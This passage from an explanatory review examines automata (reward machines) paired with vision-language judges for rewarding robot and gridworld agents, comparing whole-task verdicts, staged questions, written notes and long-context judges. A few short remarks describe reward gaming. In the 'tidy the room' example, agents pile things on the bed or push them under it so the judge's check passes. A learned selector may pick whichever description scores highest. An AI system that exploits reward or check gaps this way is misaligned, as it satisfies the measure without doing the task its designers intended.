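These figures are for the automaton with the full belief tracker. With hard tracking, agents opened the drawer and window in 59% of episodes, compared with 73% for success detection. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but a gap is plausible. The open drawer and window are both in view at the end, so judging success requires no memory of earlier steps, and an automaton that accepts every verdict, including the wrong ones, can do worse than a single question about the whole task. Success detection was also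 unreliable, falling to 32% on the same task with Flow Q-Learning. On the two tasks with the cube, even hard tracking did far better than both whole-task judges.

### Other differences between the conditions

The task "Place the cube into the drawer" has one goal, and Gemma labelled "the cube is in the drawer" correctly in 99.3% of frames. Yet agents trained on Gemma's success verdicts completed the task 2% of the time. Memory can't explain much of this gap, because the current image nearly always shows whether the cube is in the drawer.

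The two prompts differed in other ways. Only the proposition question came with reference images, one for yes and one for no. The proposition labels covered the whole recording, while success detection marked only the first successful frame in about 1,000 steps. In recordings where the robot moves objects around with no fixed goal, the cube may start in the drawer or go in more than once, and success detection would ignore every time but the first. Parac and Ardon report the accuracy of the proposition labels but not of the whole-task verdicts, so the cause remains a guess.

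In MiniWorld, the success prompt showed every eighth frame, whereas the pickup questions showed every frame. A program also moved each pickup answer to the nearest pickup action, but no program corrected the whole-task verdicts. Gemma can handle more than a hundred frames at once. For the pickup questions, it received entire episodes, which averaged about 146 frames, and 99% of the pickups it reported were real. It answered with six frame numbers, one per object, and a few lines of code can check their order. A fairer comparison would test the automaton against the same model, given the same frames and one question about the order of the pickups.

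The agents also differed in memory. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld, the agents without an automaton had a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember, while the others received the belief over stages as an input. The automaton therefore helped the policy as well as the judge, and some of the gap might remain even if the whole-task judge were perfect. In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, agents with a memory but no reward-machine structure made little progress even with true rewards. Separating the two effects would require training an agent that receives the stage as input but whole-task verdicts as reward.

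The results make the method look better than it is in a few more ways. Most of the tasks involve an order, a loop or a prohibition, which automata handle well. Experts wrote the automata used in training, and the tracker's error rates came from correctly labelled recordings. Parac and Ardon also tested each agent repeatedly during training and kept its best version. In the robot scene, this took 50 rounds of 50 episodes, or 2,500 attempts per training run. They selected the agents without an automaton in the same way, so the comparison is still fair. But a designer with a real robot could hardly run this many test attempts and might end up with a worse version.

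### Memory or simpler questions

Parac and Ardon also ran a small experiment to find out why the automaton helps. They collected 200 ideal GeoGrid episodes for each of two tasks and had Gemma score progress in every frame with GVL. They measured the rank correlation between the scores and time, which is 1 if the scores always rise.

| Task | What the judge received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
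| Reach a red object or a triangle | One question | 0.931 |
| Reach a red object or a triangle | Two questions, taking the higher score | 0.944 |
| Reach a triangle, then a circle | One question | 0.541 |
| Reach a triangle, then a circle | One question, visited objects turned yellow | 0.878 |
| Reach a triangle, then a circle | Separate scoring before and after the triangle | 0.986 |

Splitting the either-or question raised the result by only 0.013, about what chance alone could produce. Memory made a large difference on the two-step task. The yellow markers are the cleanest evidence of this because they added a visible trace of what the agent had already done without changing the judge or its question.

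The 0.986 is partly due to how the measure works. Suppose the agent reaches the triangle halfway through an episode, and a program places every score from the second half above every score from the first. The correlation with time would be 0.75 even if the scores within each half were random. If the scores rose perfectly in each half but restarted from zero after the triangle, the correlation would be only 0.5, close to the 0.541 that Gemma reached with one question. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing whether the agent has reached the triangle yet, which an automaton stores.

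The weakness of this experiment is that GVL shuffles the frames, so Gemma could not determine what came before a given image. The test shows that a judge without this history needs some of it, but not that a judge given the frames in order would need an automaton. The evidence against simpler questions is also limited because it comes from one short instruction with two alternatives.

In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) found a case where narrower questions greatly improved an agent's success. A simulated arm had to pick up a cube, and its reward was the similarity between camera images and a short description. With one description of the finished task, the agent never succeeded, because the score barely changed while the gripper was far from the cube and so gave the agent no guidance. They then wrote three descriptions, for approaching the cube, closing on it and lifting it, and rewarded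 the agent using whichever one was active. Success rose to 94%, or to 84% according to another passage of the same paper.

A fixed rule chose the description from the true distance between gripper and cube, with boundaries at 15 cm and 4 cm, so the "stage" depended only on the present state and required no memory. The scoring model was also a weak, CLIP-type judge. This result is consistent with the GeoGrid result if narrow questions mainly help weak judges, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

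Ateş and colleagues later replaced the distance rule with a small network that learned to choose the description, and success reached about 98%. The network made the same choice as the rule 73% of the time. Because its reward is the score under the description it chooses, the network risks learning to pick whichever description scores highest. A penalty for departing from the old rule limits this risk.

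### Judges that receive the whole video in order

Leaving the frames in order preserves the history that shuffling removes, but the judge can still misread progress. Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, inserted random movements into demonstrations of 27 simulated kitchen tasks, which gave 543 videos ranging from near-perfect attempts to aimless ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro then described each frame and estimated progress. With all the frames in its context, in order or shuffled, it did well on the near-perfect attempts, but on the others it often described progress that the robot had not made.

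They also asked whether particular events had happened in each video. The whole-video methods reported nearly every event that had occurred, but only 20% to 50% of the events they reported were real. GVL tended to place the real events it reported too early. In an automaton, each false report could cause a premature transition.

ROVER instead has the model name a subtask, follow it until it is finished and then name the next. The context holds three frames: the first frame of the subtask, the previous frame and the new one. The model made fewer errors this way, especially on the poor attempts. Limiting the context to three frames was enough on short tasks, such as switching an appliance on. Naming subtasks improved results further on tasks with many parts, such as picking something up and putting it elsewhere. The model works through the task one stage at a time, although ROVER has no formal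 automaton.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, made the most direct test of a long context. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model identically on first-person videos of people's everyday activities. One version received the whole video so far, while the other received only the newest two seconds and its own written record of the task's steps and which of them were done. The whole-video version fell further behind as the videos got longer. Its response time grew almost in proportion to the video's length, while the other version's stayed constant.

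This favours a compact record over a long context, but the record is not an automaton. The model can merge, split or reorder the steps at every update, and no rule stops it from marking a step as done out of order. The videos were also short, averaging 22 seconds, and the model was small.

The comparison with larger models is less one-sided. GPT-5, with no special training, received the videos in order, with some frames left out if there were too many. On the everyday videos, it judged correctly whether the whole task was complete 74.9% of the time, against 76.1% for the trained model with the written record. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5 scored 90.1% and the trained model 98.8%. The difference was larger in locating the current step, which an automaton requires but a reward given only at the end does not. In the simulated tasks, GPT-5's progress estimate fell within the right step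 50.5% of the time, against 91.7% for the trained model.

In much longer videos, formal logic can help find the relevant part. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) tested questions about the order of events in videos of up to an hour. As in NeuS-V, the system turns the text into propositions and a temporal formula and scores the propositions throughout the video. A model checker then finds the part that satisfies the formula, and a vision-language model answers the question from that part alone. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49.6% without selection to 58.3%. When the researchers asked a model directly which parts were relevant, without using the formula, accuracy fell to 40.1%.

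GPT-4o received only 32 frames from each video, or about one every two minutes for an hour-long video. The formula may therefore have compensated more for sparse sampling than for poor reasoning about time. On questions about films, the same method raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy only from 50.7% to 53.7%. Shah and colleagues also warn that one missed event can make the whole formula false, causing the method to discard the right part of the video. Checking every proposition throughout a long video is also slow, and *RT-NeuS* (2026) tries to speed it up.

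All these comparisons use small models or models from 2025 or earlier. A video model trained for the purpose can often work without an automaton, as SOLE-R1 did on 24 of 40 robot tasks. No published test appears to give one of the strongest models of late 2026 the full video in order and compare its verdicts with those of the same model inside an automaton. For tasks with two or three visible steps, asking the model a single question about the whole video might well work better than using an automaton by now.

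### Rewards along the way

Stages also let a designer reward an agent before it finishes the task. In the GeoGrid tests, rewards for progress through the stages made learning faster but hardly changed the final result. Work on longer tasks has found similar results and shows that the stages don't have to be formal.

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VLLR. A language model turns the instruction and a map of the rooms and objects in a simulated house into an ordered list of subgoals. A vision-language model then uses this list and the two latest camera images to judge which subgoal the robot is working on and estimate progress on the whole task. The robot earns a reward whenever the progress estimate exceeds its previous maximum.

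The list works like a row of stages, except that the current stage is part of the model's answer instead of being stored in a program. It is also vulnerable to premature transitions that can't be reversed. If the model mistakes another object for the target and reports 90% progress, the agent gets no reward for real progress until the estimate passes 90%. Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discard isolated peaks. The neighbours include later frames, so the filter works only on finished recordings.

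The agent received these progress rewards for only the first 200,000 steps of training, to give it a rough idea of which situations are promising. For the remaining steps, up to 50 million, its reward came from true success in the simulator and a small bonus for decisive action. On a task of finding and picking up an object, success was 65.2% with the true reward alone, 68.0% with the progress rewards at the start, 69.2% with the bonus, and 70.7% with both. The gain from the judge is modest, and the experiment can't show how much the subgoal list contributed because it didn't test a version without the list. Keeping true success in the reward also leaves the agent little room to exploit the judge, but this requires a way to measure success without the judge.

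Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of intermediate reward by training an already trained household agent for 50,000 more steps in simulation. Rewarding each subgoal the agent actually completed left its success rate at 42%. Rewards from their progress model, which also credit progress within a subgoal, raised it to 50%. Neither reward helped on the longest tasks, which had five subgoals. Rewarding only completed subgoals may therefore be too sparse for a short period of training, even with perfect labels.

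### A record that people and programs can check

An automaton produces a log of stages and the verdicts that caused each change of stage. If the robot shuts an empty drawer, a person can look up which verdict moved the task on and inspect the image it was based on. A yes-or-no answer about a whole video doesn't show which step to check.

Written notes can serve the same purpose. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 simulated tasks that depend on something no longer in view, such as pressing a button after an object has passed four times. One model looks at each short interval and writes at most one line about what changed. A program checks each line against an object detector's output before it enters the record. A second model reads only this record and writes the next subgoal for a fixed robot policy.

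Without the check, the note-writing model sometimes reported an action as finished because it usually would be by then, not because the images showed it. In one task, a button disappears when the robot presses it. If the model reports a press while the detector still finds the button in every frame, the program holds the report back and the robot keeps trying, so the wrong report causes a delay instead of a premature transition.

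| Source of the robot's subgoals | Average success |
|---|---|
| None, policy trained directly on the tasks | 17.9% |
| A model that selects and interprets key frames | 42.4% |
| Checked written notes | 66.0% |
| Simulator, without object positions | 49.6% |
| Simulator, with object positions | 84.1% |

Written notes can evidently do much of an automaton's job, and they also suit tasks for which nobody has drawn a diagram. It is hard to tell how much of the lead over key frames comes from the notes, because the detector supplied exact object positions, and the two simulator rows show that these matter a great deal. The system is also closer to an automaton than it first appears, because when the plan is a known sequence, the program keeps a pointer to the current step and moves it only after the step's completion has been checked.

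Liu and colleagues could trace every failure to a wrong or missing line. *HeLM* (2026) similarly separates detecting events from writing notes, and did better than other memory methods on ten real-world tasks. *MemoryVAM* (2026) instead keeps memory inside the policy and reports a rise from 5% to 42.5% on tasks that require recall, but a person can't read that memory to find out what went wrong.

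An automaton still has one advantage over free text because a model checker can examine all its possible histories in advance. If a model instead writes notes as it goes, the designer can only check each line as it arrives.

### Counting and unknown steps

Some tasks don't fit into a finite set of stages. Suppose a robot puts plates on a table and must then add the same number of forks. An automaton with ten stages can't handle every number of plates. There are eleven counts from 0 to 10, so at least two must lead to the same stage. The automaton then accepts the same number of forks in both cases, which is wrong for at least one of them.

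The problem disappears if the number of objects has a known limit. For at most eight plates, nine stages can record the number of plates and eight more can record the number of forks still missing. If everything stays in view, the designer could also leave the counting to the judge by asking whether there is a fork beside every plate. For events that leave no trace, such as an object passing by, a program can keep an ordinary counter next to the automaton, but the count still depends on the judge detecting each event. If the judge detects each event with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it detects all of ten events only about 60% of the time.

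It is also hard to write an automaton for a task when some of its steps aren't known in advance. "Search each room until you find the keys" needs only one searching stage, however many rooms there are. But if the keys are in a locked cabinet, the task needs a step that was not in the plan. VLLR avoids this problem by giving the language model a map of the whole house, which a robot in an unfamiliar home would not have.

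An automaton is harder to change in the middle of a task than a written plan, to which a model can simply add a line. The tracker has to carry its belief over to the new stages, the designer has to repeat any proof, and a policy trained with the old stages may not work in the new ones. Prob-IRM, for instance, restarts policy learning after every change. Automata therefore suit tasks that a robot repeats in much the same form better than errands that change along the way.

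### "Tidy the room"

Suppose the instruction is "tidy the room". The shortest automaton has two stages and one proposition, *tidy*. It adds nothing, because asking the judge whether the room is tidy only restates the instruction as a question.

A designer could do better by deciding what tidying involves. Say the robot should put away the clothes, remove the used dishes, clear the floor and then vacuum, without throwing away anything of value. This gives three lasting propositions (*clothes*, *dishes* and *floor*) and two events (*vacuumed* and *discarded*). The automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when all three propositions are true, and returns to $u_0$ if any of them stops being true. It moves from $u_1$ to $u_A$ if all three are still true when the robot finishes vacuuming. If *discarded* occurs in $u_0$ or $u_1$, the automaton moves to $u_R$.

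| Proposition | What the automaton fixes | What the judge's question has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| *clothes* | Vacuuming counts only after the clothes are away | Is a jumper over the back of a chair put away? |
| *dishes* | A used plate left behind keeps the task open | Is a half-full glass of water a used dish? |
| *floor* | If something falls, the robot must clear it up first | Is a half-finished jigsaw a loose object? |
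| *discarded* | Throwing away something of value ends the task | Is last week's newspaper rubbish? |

The automaton defines the order, the prohibition and the way back exactly, so a person can check them on paper. The vagueness of "tidy" is now in the questions the judge answers. The question about the newspaper is the most delicate because a false yes to *discarded* ends the task permanently.

Questions like these may have no correct answer to measure the judge against. Suppose two people who share the room label 100 photographs for *clothes* and disagree on 20. On each of those 20, the judge can agree with only one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. The belief tracker needs the judge's true and false positive rates, which depend on whose labels the designer uses. The two people would have to agree on a rule about chairs before a better model could help.

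The list can also be wrong. If a robot piles everything on the bed, *floor* is true and the judge has made no mistake, but the designer forgot to mention the bed. An agent in training is likely to find such a gap because piling things up is easier than putting them away. This differs from pushing everything under the bed, which makes a strict reading of *floor* false even though a camera at standing height shows a clear floor.

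Here a general-purpose model has an advantage over the list. It might point out the heap on the bed or a fallen lamp when asked whether anything still looks untidy, even though the designer thought of neither. The designer could add this question to the last arrow, so that the robot finishes only if the judge finds nothing more to do. But that brings the vague question back at the end of the task, and if the judge is too strict, the robot might never finish.
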